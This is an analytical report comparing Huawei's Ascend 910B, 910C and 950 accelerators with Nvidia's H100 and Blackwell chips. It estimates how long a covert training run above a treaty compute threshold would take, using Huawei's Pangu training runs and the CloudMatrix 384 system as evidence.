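# How far Chinese AI chips trail Nvidia's, and how long a secret training run on them would take

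## What decides how long a training run takes

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of training. Nvidia sells the most powerful ones. US export rules restrict what it can sell to China, and Chinese developers have turned in part to domestic accelerators, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. These chips are slower than Nvidia's, and China can make fewer of them.

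This matters for proposals to limit AI training by international agreement. Suppose a state accepts such a limit but has only domestically made chips. A covert training run (an undeclared run above the limit) would take longer on those chips than on the same number of Nvidia chips. Would the delay give inspectors useful extra time?

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a Verifier could check whether a Prover, which may be a company or a government, has followed rules on training. The Prover is assumed to be a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors cannot tell a forbidden run from a permitted one by looking at the building, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit therefore proposed that chip firmware save occasional snapshots of the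 model in memory, and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips to work out whether a forbidden run had taken place in the past few months. The scheme covers only chips that inspectors know about, so it cannot catch runs small enough to be done on untracked chips. To catch those, inspectors must first find the site, and the number of days they have to do so depends on the length of the run.

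### The formula

The length of a run follows from four quantities:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak throughput × utilisation × 86,400)

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to work out how much computation went into a model from its training time.

Total FLOP is the amount of arithmetic in the whole run, where one FLOP is one operation on non-integer numbers. For language models, the usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP, and computing the correction to that parameter afterwards takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only those active parameters.

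"Chips" means the number of chips working on the run at once. Peak throughput is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that one chip could reach if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves on useful training work. *Estimation*, the methods page of the research institute Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Chips lose the rest to waiting, mostly for data from their own memory or from other chips. The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

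In Epoch AI's worked example, an OpenAI image model took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100, an older accelerator with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s (125 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation is nearly always the weak point in such estimates, since developers often do not publish it.

For example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s and run at 40% utilisation. Halving any one of the number of chips, their peak throughput or their utilisation doubles the time to 58 days. These effects multiply, so 10,000 chips with half the peak throughput and only 30% utilisation need 77 days.

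A state whose chips are half as fast can complete the same training run by either taking twice as long or using twice as many chips. Slower chips therefore give inspectors more time only if the state cannot get enough additional chips.

Developers working openly also make this trade. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2) are not worthwhile. Methods and hardware improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one still in a very long run. Developers who reach that limit can add chips instead of extending the run. The need for secrecy gives a state another reason to prefer short runs, though it may also accept a long one that no company would.

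### Why the number format matters

A chip's peak throughput depends on how many bits it uses to store each value. Formats with more bits are more precise but, as Epoch AI notes, need more storage and computation. As new hardware made lower-precision formats faster, developers moved from training in 16-bit formats (FP16 and BF16) towards an 8-bit one (FP8), and research has now reached 4-bit formats (FP4).

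A chip runs faster in FP8 only if its circuits support the format. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and doesn't support FP8. Its successor, the H100, is about 3.2 times as fast at 16 bits and doubles its speed again in FP8, which Nvidia gives as 6.4 times the A100's 16-bit speed. Like the A100, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, lacks native FP8.

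FP8 can at most double the speed of a training run, however. Software for FP8 training on the H100 switches between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic from layer to layer, because some calculations need more precision than FP8 provides, and the 16-bit parts run no faster than before.

Four-bit training is at an earlier stage. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format in which each stored value is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 values is multiplied by a shared scale factor to match the range of the original numbers. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this format and compared it with an FP8 version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model's validation loss, which measures its error on text kept out of the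 training data, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the run used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. Nvidia's researchers were testing whether the method produces a good model, and did not set out to measure how much time it saves.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) judged that earlier work had not settled how to train in 4 bits. They compared recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and combined the best parts into a new one, which came closer to BF16 training than Nvidia's 2025 recipe did. Even with this recipe, training broke down after 300 billion tokens when they put every layer of the 8-billion model into 4 bits. Training stayed stable when they left the last 15% of the network in BF16. They also found that short trials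 are a poor guide, because weaker recipes often look better at the start and the ranking does not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Anyone moving a large run to 4 bits therefore risks finding a fault only after using much of the compute.

Those 16-bit layers remove much of the speedup from 4-bit training. On Nvidia's GB200 systems, FP8 arithmetic is twice as fast as BF16, and FP4 is four times as fast. If 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs in FP4, the calculation takes 36% of the all-BF16 time, against 50% for a run wholly in FP8. In this idealised case, 4-bit training is about 1.4 times as fast as 8-bit, compared with a factor of two in the specification. For now, FP8 is the fairer basis for comparing chips on training, while peak FP4 figures are a better guide to what a chip may do later.

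### The H100 as a yardstick

This report uses the H100, which began shipping in 2022, as its common unit of computing power. The chip's peak is 989.5 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8. Nvidia's specification table lists figures twice as high, 1,979 and 3,958, which the chip can reach only with sparsity, a technique in which it skips values that are zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so this report uses the lower, "dense" figures.

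Put into the formula, they give the following times for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s.

| Utilisation | 16-bit | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 390 days | 195 days |
| 40% | 292 days | 146 days |
| 50% | 234 days | 117 days |

The spread is wide. The same 10,000 chips can need less than four months or more than a year, depending only on the number format and on how well the software keeps the chips busy. (The FP8 column assumes the full doubling, so real FP8 runs would fall somewhere between the two columns.)

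Chips support different number formats, so US export rules compare them by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result, excluding any speedup from sparsity. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either bit length, more than three times that threshold.

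An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the amount of compute that has the TPP of one H100. Analysts can use it to add up the compute of different chips, but they don't all calculate it the same way. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and warns that TPP can give different ratios. Nvidia's newer B300, for example, reaches 13,500 TFLOP/s in FP4 and about a third of that in FP8, so it counts as 2.3 H100e by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by TPP.

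The H100e measure is too generous to chips without FP8. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia divides the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's, because there is no FP8 figure for the 910C. TPP gives the same result. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no FP8 would therefore count as one H100e, even though an H100 training in FP8 could finish the same run in as little as half the time.

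Both measures also cover only peak arithmetic, not memory, the links between chips, or software. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second, but its memory delivers only 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Unless the software uses each byte in about 590 operations, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Frontier training also spreads the work over tens of thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so a slow link holds up the rest. In the formula, all these losses appear as lower utilisation. Epoch AI expects Huawei's real performance to fall short of its H100e figure, chiefly because CANN, the software layer for Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. An H100e total therefore covers only chips and peak throughput, so the analyst has to estimate utilisation from evidence about actual training runs.

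### What limits the number of chips

Since extra chips can make up for slow ones, the supply of working chips matters as much as their speed. One limit on supply is yield, the share of dies on a wafer, or of finished packages, that work. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip is the whole packaged device, which may contain several dies.) A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so a manufacturer that enlarges its dies to gain speed also discards a larger share of them.

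The other is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks beside the compute die, with thousands of fine, short wires in between. Leading AI chips depend on HBM, and Epoch AI regards it as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production in 2026, ahead of the compute dies.

### The threshold, and two different gaps

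The remaining quantity, total FLOP, is the one an agreement can fix. A compute threshold is the total FLOP, or the chip capacity, above which the agreement bans or monitors training. Nvidia's 4-bit report puts the training of a frontier model at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (10²⁵ to several times 10²⁶ FLOP).

The wording of a treaty's threshold affects states with slow chips. Epoch AI counts every FLOP equally, whatever its precision. If a treaty did the same, a state whose chips support FP8 would reach the threshold in about half as many days as a state whose chips have the same 16-bit speed but no FP8. Shavit's framework also allows rules that count chip-hours, which would restrict owners of slow chips more because they need more chip-hours to train the same model.

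Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but that comparison is with Nvidia chips that are also improving. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is already about seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach roughly 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia releases new generations.

New Nvidia products do not change how long a run on Huawei chips takes to reach a fixed number of FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 in FP8. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 Ascend 950s at 40% utilisation would therefore take 292 days, about twice as long as on the same number of H100s at the same utilisation. According to its published plans, Huawei will double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. If it keeps to those plans and utilisation holds steady,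 the same run on 10,000 Ascend 970s would take 73 days, leaving inspectors a quarter of the time to detect it, even if Huawei had fallen further behind Nvidia by then.

This second gap is the one that matters for a covert run. As long as other states keep to the agreement, none of them trains above the threshold on Nvidia's newest chips, so the violator has no faster rival to catch. The relative gap would matter again if the agreement collapsed and open competition resumed.

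A fixed threshold becomes outdated. Epoch AI projected that, without an agreement, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and doubted that 10²⁶ FLOP would remain a workable regulatory threshold. Better training methods also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on Epoch AI's central estimate. Negotiators might respond by lowering the threshold, which would make smaller, quicker runs illegal. If the threshold were a tenth as high, the 292-day run on Ascend 950s would take 29 days.

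## Ascend 910B and the Pangu training runs

In April and May 2025, Huawei published reports on two large runs that trained Pangu language models on its own Ascend 910B chips, the generation before the 910C. The reports give utilisation figures and enough detail to estimate how long the first run took and how fast the second one went.

### The chip

Huawei released the first Ascend 910, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in 2019. US export rules ended that arrangement in 2020, so Huawei redesigned the chip for production in China. The redesigned chip, the 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two generations using documentation from Huawei and documentation for more than 20 servers containing the chips.

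Each AI core on the die has a matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic, and one or two vector units for simpler operations. The first 910 has 30 to 32 active cores on a 456 mm² compute die, while the 910B has only 20 to 25 active cores. CSET suggests that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, may have produced dies with so many faulty cores that Huawei had to leave some switched off, or that Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more of them from each wafer. In CSET's example, removing six cores would shrink the die to 422 mm² and raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131.

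Both explanations assume that SMIC makes the chip. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC made the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs. This doesn't affect how fast a 910B trains a model, but if SemiAnalysis is right, the number of 910Bs in use is weak evidence of how many chips China can make by itself.

Most 910Bs have 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100. CSET lists the memory's speed as 1,600 GB/s, while *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, lists 1,800 GB/s. Both figures are about half the H100's 3,350 GB/s. But the 910B also performs fewer operations per second, so it needs less data per second. At the lower memory speed, the fastest 910B must perform 250 operations on each byte it reads to run at full speed, compared with 295 for an H100 working in 16 bits. Memory speed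 is therefore no more of a bottleneck on the 910B than on the H100.

### Which speed figure to use

Published 16-bit figures for the chip range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, mostly because Huawei sells several variants.

| Chip | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019), fastest model | 320 | 32 GB |
| 910B4 | 280 | 32 GB |
| 910B3 | 313 | 64 GB |
| 910B2 | 376 | 64 GB |
| 910B1 | 400 | 64 GB |

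The 320 TFLOP/s figure is for the older chip. A Huawei data sheet hosted by CMC Microsystems (2021), a Canadian microelectronics organisation, lists a server with eight first-generation 910s at 2.56, 2.24 or 2 PFLOP/s, depending on the version, which is 320, 280 or 250 TFLOP/s per chip. The generations are easy to confuse because one first-generation model is called the "Ascend 910 B".

The 910B variants differ in their number of active cores and clock speed. CSET calculates that each core performs 8,704 operations per clock cycle, so 20 cores at 1.8 GHz give 313 TFLOP/s, the figure for the 910B3. At the same speed, 24 cores give 376 TFLOP/s, the figure Chen and colleagues list for the 910B2. The 910B1 reached 400 TFLOP/s with 25 cores, but Huawei later seems to have reduced it to 24, and CSET found no performance figure for that version.

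Huawei also changed how it calculates TFLOP/s. It counted only the matrix units for the first 910, but added the vector units for the 910B. CSET attributes 20 of the 80 TFLOP/s gained between the two generations to this change.

The calculations below use 400 TFLOP/s, or 0.40 H100e, as the default for a 910B. CSET and Chen and colleagues both give this figure for the top variant, and it yields the shortest training time, which is the cautious assumption for an inspector. Where the variant is uncertain, as in the Pangu runs, the calculations use a range starting at 313 TFLOP/s.

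### INT8 but no FP8

The 910B has an 8-bit mode, INT8, which stores whole numbers. Chen and colleagues give the 910B1 a peak of 800 trillion INT8 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* does not list FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, among the 910 series' formats.

FP8 suits training better than INT8. An INT8 value is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale factor, so INT8 values are evenly spaced. FP8 values are close together near zero and further apart as they grow. The corrections a model receives during training vary enormously in size, and if the INT8 scale is wide enough for the largest, many of the small ones round to zero. Developers therefore use INT8 mainly to run finished models, whose values they can measure in advance to choose the scale.

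Training on a 910B therefore normally means 16-bit training. An H100 is about 2.5 times as fast as the top 910B in that format, and up to 4.9 times as fast if the H100 uses FP8. The 910B's 0.40 H100e falls to about 0.20 when the H100 runs in FP8. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 supports FP8 at twice its 16-bit speed, according to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI hardware.

### Pangu Ultra

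*Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a dense model, in which each token passes through all 135 billion parameters. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, eight to a server. The links between servers run at 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s), a small fraction of the speed at which a chip reads its own memory.

The team divided the work in three ways:

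- The eight chips in a server shared the arithmetic of each layer. This needs constant exchange of data, and the links inside a server are the fastest.
- Eight servers formed a pipeline. Each held some of the model's 94 layers and passed its results on to the next.
- The 64 chips in a pipeline held one complete copy of the model, and 128 copies worked on different text at the same time.

A pipeline wastes time as it fills and empties, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it. With p stages and n small batches of text per step, the idle share of the time is:

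(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

For most of the run, each step covered 2,048 texts, or 16 for each copy of the model. With eight stages, the formula gives an idle share of 7 ÷ 23, or about 30%. Huawei reduced this to 6.8% by giving each chip six thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, so that work reached the last chip sooner. This multiplies n by six in the formula. After the team also balanced the load between stages, utilisation was about 43%.

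Further changes raised it from 43% to just over 52%. The team broke large calculations into pieces, so that a chip could send one result while it computed the next. They also used a version of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, that Huawei had written for Ascend chips. They merged small operations so that the chips went back to memory less often. The increase was nine percentage points, which means about a fifth more training per day, though *Pangu Ultra* describes it as a relative improvement of 9%.

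The pipeline formula also helps show how well a state can make up for slow chips by using more of them. If Huawei had doubled the cluster to 16,384 chips and kept the same number of texts per step, each copy of the model would have had eight texts instead of 16, and the idle share would have risen from 6.8% to 12.7%. Twice the chips would then have trained the model only 1.87 times as fast, before counting any extra delay from the larger network. Huawei could have avoided this loss by processing more texts per step, but beyond some point the model learns less per token as steps get larger.

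At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens comes to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Huawei puts the total at about 29% of the FLOP used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta gave that model's total as 3.8 × 10²⁵, so Huawei's figure implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵, close to the six-FLOP estimate. The table leaves out attention, which would raise that estimate by at most about 7% at the text length Huawei mostly used.

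Three variants of the 910B have 64 GB of memory, so the table covers all three. It compares them with the same number of H100s at the same utilisation.

| 8,192 chips | Days at 52% utilisation | Days at 43% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 910B3, 16-bit | 93 | 112 |
| 910B2, 16-bit | 77 | 93 |
| 910B1, 16-bit | 73 | 88 |
| H100, 16-bit | 29 | 36 |
| H100, FP8 (full doubling) | 15 | 18 |

At Huawei's final utilisation, the run needed 73 to 93 days. The H100s would have needed 29 days in 16-bit arithmetic and at best 15 in FP8. The 910Bs therefore needed 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as the H100s would in 16-bit, and about five to six times as long as they would in FP8. The gap would be smaller if the H100s ran at 40% utilisation, in the middle of Epoch AI's typical range, because they would then need 38 days in 16-bit and 19 in FP8.

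These times assume uninterrupted training. Real runs take longer because chips fail and developers have to restart from a saved copy. Instability in the model can also slow training. Huawei reports that Pangu Ultra had no loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error that can do lasting damage) and credits changes to how it scaled the numbers inside the model. In a test on a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model, the usual design produced spikes and Huawei's did not.

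Pangu Ultra's training run also used only about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is small compared with the limits an agreement might set. The same 8,192 chips would have to run for 680 to 870 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at that utilisation, so a state with only 910Bs would almost certainly want a larger cluster.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

A month later, Huawei reported much lower utilisation for a different kind of model, a mixture of experts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by the same team, describes a model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of which are active for any one token. Each expert layer contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts. A router selects eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token.

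This design needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model but more communication between chips. The experts are spread over many chips, so at each expert layer a chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. The same exchange happens in reverse when training computes the corrections. Because each token needs less arithmetic, a chip also has less to do while it waits for data. If the router sends many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind and all the others wait for them.

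Huawei's first setup, on about 4,000 chips, reached a utilisation of 18.9%. The team raised this to 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, an improvement of 58.7%, in four steps:

| Change | Total gain over the first setup |
|---|---|
| Saving memory by recalculating some results and moving others to the server's main memory | 15.8% |
| Sending data while the chips calculate | 28.6% |
| Removing delays in the ordinary processors that issue instructions to the accelerators | 49.2% |
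| Merging small operations | 58.7% |

The largest single gain came from fixing a bottleneck in the ordinary processors, which had been too slow to keep the accelerators supplied with instructions. The team also changed how tokens moved between chips, first exchanging them between servers and then distributing them within each server over the faster links. Huawei reports that 95% of the communication then overlapped with calculation. During training, the team moved experts between chips to even out the load, and credits this with a relative improvement of about 10% in utilisation. The team expected further gains from new merged operations, which were still in development.

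The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or 126 billion a day. At that rate, it would take 105 days to process 13.2 trillion tokens, as many as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra. That run would use 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP estimate, less than a third of Pangu Ultra's total. The same number of H100s at the same utilisation would take 33 to 42 days in 16-bit arithmetic, depending on the 910B variant, and at best half as long in FP8.

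A covert developer can use a mixture-of-experts model to reach a given level of ability with fewer FLOP. On Huawei's tests, its Pangu model of this type matched DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of the time. But this design uses the chips less efficiently, so it reduces training time by a smaller percentage than it reduces FLOP.

### How reliable are the figures?

Huawei reports 30.0% utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE, but its reported training speed implies only 14 to 18%, assuming six FLOP per token for each of the 39 billion active parameters. On that assumption, 1.46 million tokens per second amounts to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 57 TFLOP/s for each of 6,000 chips. Utilisation of 30.0% would mean 94 TFLOP/s on a 910B3 or 120 on a 910B1. Huawei's figures for the first setup show the same discrepancy, so a misprint is unlikely.

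Part of the gap arises because the six-FLOP estimate leaves out attention, which is a larger share of the arithmetic here than in Pangu Ultra because the rest of the model does much less per token. If the attention units are the same size as in Pangu Ultra, they add about a fifth to the total for texts of 4,096 tokens and about two-fifths for texts of 8,192. That raises the result to between 69 and 81 TFLOP/s, still short of 94. Huawei may also have counted other work, such as an additional layer that predicts more than one token ahead, or it may have measured against a lower peak.

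The token rate is the safer number for an analyst because it doesn't depend on how Huawei counts FLOP or which chip variant it used. At the reported token rate, the cluster would need 339 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on the six-FLOP estimate, compared with 161 to 205 days at 30.0% of peak. The estimate of 73 to 93 days for Pangu Ultra is based on a utilisation figure, so it would be too low if Huawei counted FLOP generously there too. Attention could explain little of any such gap for Pangu Ultra, because it makes up only a small part of a dense model's arithmetic.

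Both utilisation figures come from Huawei's staff, and the company had a commercial interest in good results. *Pangu Ultra* ends its summary by offering the model and the training system to customers. CSET found that the original 910 matched Nvidia's A100 on paper but fell short of it in practice, which is some reason for caution.

The runs also show the chip under favourable conditions. Before training the mixture-of-experts model, Huawei simulated how around 10,000 designs would run on the 910B and chose the fastest overall. The chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, for example, so the team picked dimensions divisible by 16. The simulator somewhat underestimated training time, predicting 15.5 seconds for a step that took 17.2. A developer who brings an existing design to the 910B does not have the advantage of a model fitted to the chip. Chen and colleagues, who also work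 for Huawei, write that simply adapting software written for Nvidia's chips is costly and slows training down. DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train on Ascend chips suggests that outside developers can do much worse than Huawei.

Unlike an ordinary customer, a state planning a covert run could choose a model to suit the chip and might well have help from Huawei's engineers. Inspectors who assumed an average developer's results could therefore overestimate how long the run would take. A sensible upper figure for them is 52% utilization for a dense model, even if few other users of the 910B ever reach it.

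## Ascend 910C and the 384-chip CloudMatrix system

Huawei made the Ascend 910C faster than the 910B mainly by putting two 910B-class dies into one package. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of these chips. Both designs make up for slow processors by using more of them, so performance depends on how quickly the processors can exchange data.

### Two dies in one package

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Huawei engineers, lists a peak of about 376 TFLOP/s at 16 bits for each die. The 910B2 has the same peak. Each die has 24 active cores and 64 GB of memory with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, so the two-die package has 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s in total.

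Chip makers often mount the dies of one package on a shared interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. besthub.dev's *Can Huawei's Ascend 910C Challenge Nvidia's H100?* reports that each die in the 910C instead has its own interposer, and that the dies connect through the base of the package. This design is cheaper and easier to produce, but the site estimates that it carries only a tenth to a twentieth as much data as Nvidia's best packaging. Huawei gives the link's speed as 270 GB/s in each direction, about a sixth of the speed at which a die reads its own memory.

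*StrataCL* (Hu, Qin et al., 2026), a paper from Peking University, Huawei and other institutions, measures how fast one die can exchange data with others in a CloudMatrix system.

| Location of the other die | Speed (GB/s) | Delay (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Same chip | 210 | 0.2 |
| Another chip, same server | 170 | 0.7 |
| Another server | 150 | 2.1 |

Sending data to the other die in the same 910C is only 1.4 times as fast as sending it to another server, so developers gain little by treating the chip as one large accelerator. Zuo and colleagues place one expert of a mixture-of-experts model on each die, and Hu and colleagues report the size of a training run in dies. For training, a 910C is close to two 910Bs, and a developer has to divide the model among two processors per chip.

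### Comparison with the H100 and B200

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the 910C at 780 TFLOP/s, while Zuo and colleagues give 752. One more active core on each die would explain the difference. The calculations here use 780, which gives the shorter training time and matches the total Huawei advertises for the 384-chip system.

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
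|---|---|---|---|
| Peak at 16 bits (TFLOP/s) | 780 | 989.5 | 2,500 |
| Peak in FP8 (TFLOP/s) | no FP8 | 1,979 | 5,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Days for 10²⁶ FLOP, 16-bit | 371 | 292 | 116 |
| Days for 10²⁶ FLOP, fastest training format | 371 | 146 | 58 |

(The last two rows assume 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and the last one also assumes that FP8 doubles the speed of the whole run.)

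In 16-bit arithmetic, the 910C has 79% of the H100's peak computing speed and 31% of the B200's. It has no FP8 mode, so if the Nvidia chips train in FP8, these shares fall to 39% and 16%. Memory is a smaller handicap, because the 910C has more of it than the H100 and reads it almost as fast.

The 910C's total processing performance is 780 × 16 = 12,480, compared with about 15,800 for the H100, or 0.79 H100e. Its INT8 mode gives the same result because it performs twice as many operations at half the bit length. The common claim that the 910C reaches 80% of an H100 uses the same comparison. besthub.dev attributes it to the analyst Lennart Heim, who put the chip at about 800 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, or 81% of the H100's peak. The claim is correct for 16-bit arithmetic, but an inspector who used it to estimate training time would be assuming that the H100s don't train in FP8.

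### The 60% claim

A second widely repeated figure is that the 910C delivers 60% of the H100's performance at inference, which means running a finished model. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes the figure to tests by DeepSeek. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report by the Chinese outlet AGI Hunt. According to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, the DeepSeek reports behind the figure have since disappeared and the details are unavailable. Tom's Hardware nevertheless repeated the figure when covering a 2026 training result.

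The 60% figure is hard to interpret without the test conditions. If both chips used the same precision and the test depended on arithmetic speed, 60% would mean that the 910C reached about three-quarters as high a percentage of its peak speed as the H100 did. If the test mostly measured text generation, which depends on memory speed, the two chips should have been almost level, and 60% would be a poor result. If the H100 ran in FP8 and the 910C in 16 bits, 60% would be a good result.

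Huawei's own inference results are better documented. Zuo and colleagues ran an INT8 version of DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384 and processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second on each chip. At two operations for each of the 37 billion parameters active per token, that is about 495 trillion useful operations per second per chip. The 910C runs INT8 at twice its 16-bit speed. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that DeepSeek also converts its models to INT8 when it runs them on 910Cs.

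As on the 910B, INT8 is poorly suited to training. A 2026 training project on the 910C, described below, reached about 267 TFLOP/s per chip, little more than half the rate Huawei achieved in inference.

Training also makes heavier demands on the whole system. Answering a user's question takes only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and if one of those chips fails, the other copies keep working. In training, all the copies have to combine their corrections at every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others. The press reports that spread the 60% figure also quote Yuchen Jin, whom they link to DeepSeek, calling long-term training reliability a critical weakness of Chinese chips.

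### How CloudMatrix 384 works

CloudMatrix 384 extends the fast network from the eight chips of a single server, as in the Pangu Ultra cluster, to 384.

The system has 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more hold the switches that connect them. Each chip can send 392 GB/s into the network. Zuo and colleagues describe the network as non-blocking, meaning the switches can handle every chip sending at full speed at once. They measured a die reading data at 164 GB/s from another server and at 167 GB/s from a chip in its own server.

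Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Most of the figures below are SemiAnalysis estimates reproduced by Tom's Hardware.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak at 16 bits | 300 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s |
| Peak in FP8 | no FP8 | 360 PFLOP/s |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB |
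| Network speed per chip | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei's system has enough chips, five times as many as Nvidia's GB200 rack, to more than make up for each one being a third as fast. This is true at 16 bits, where Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast. But if the Nvidia rack trains in FP8, it can be up to 1.2 times as fast as Huawei's system. Matching one GB200 rack takes about 230 of the 910C chips in 16-bit training, and about 460 if the rack uses FP8.

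The larger memory is an advantage for training. A common training setup keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the weights, the latest corrections and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs about 26 TB, which fits in one CloudMatrix system but would take two GB200 racks. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) notes that the same network connects the chips to the system's 192 ordinary processors. Software can therefore move some of this data to the processors' cheaper memory and back with less delay.

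### The price in optics and power

Nvidia wires its 72 chips together with copper, which works only over short distances. The CloudMatrix 384 is spread over 16 racks, so it needs optical links, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. SemiAnalysis counts 6,912 transceivers in the system, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a comparable 256-chip design based on the H100 in 2022 but never put it into production. According to SemiAnalysis, the transceivers and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

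The number of transceivers matters for long training runs. If each one failed on average once in a million hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, a single CloudMatrix system would have a failure about every six days. The 26 systems needed to hold 10,000 chips would have one about every five and a half hours. Whether each failure interrupts training depends on how well the network can route around it. In a speech published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company had made optical connections 100 times more reliable for its next generation of systems. He also described protection that switches to another path within 100 billionths of a second. The failure rate can't be calculated from the 100-fold improvement alone.

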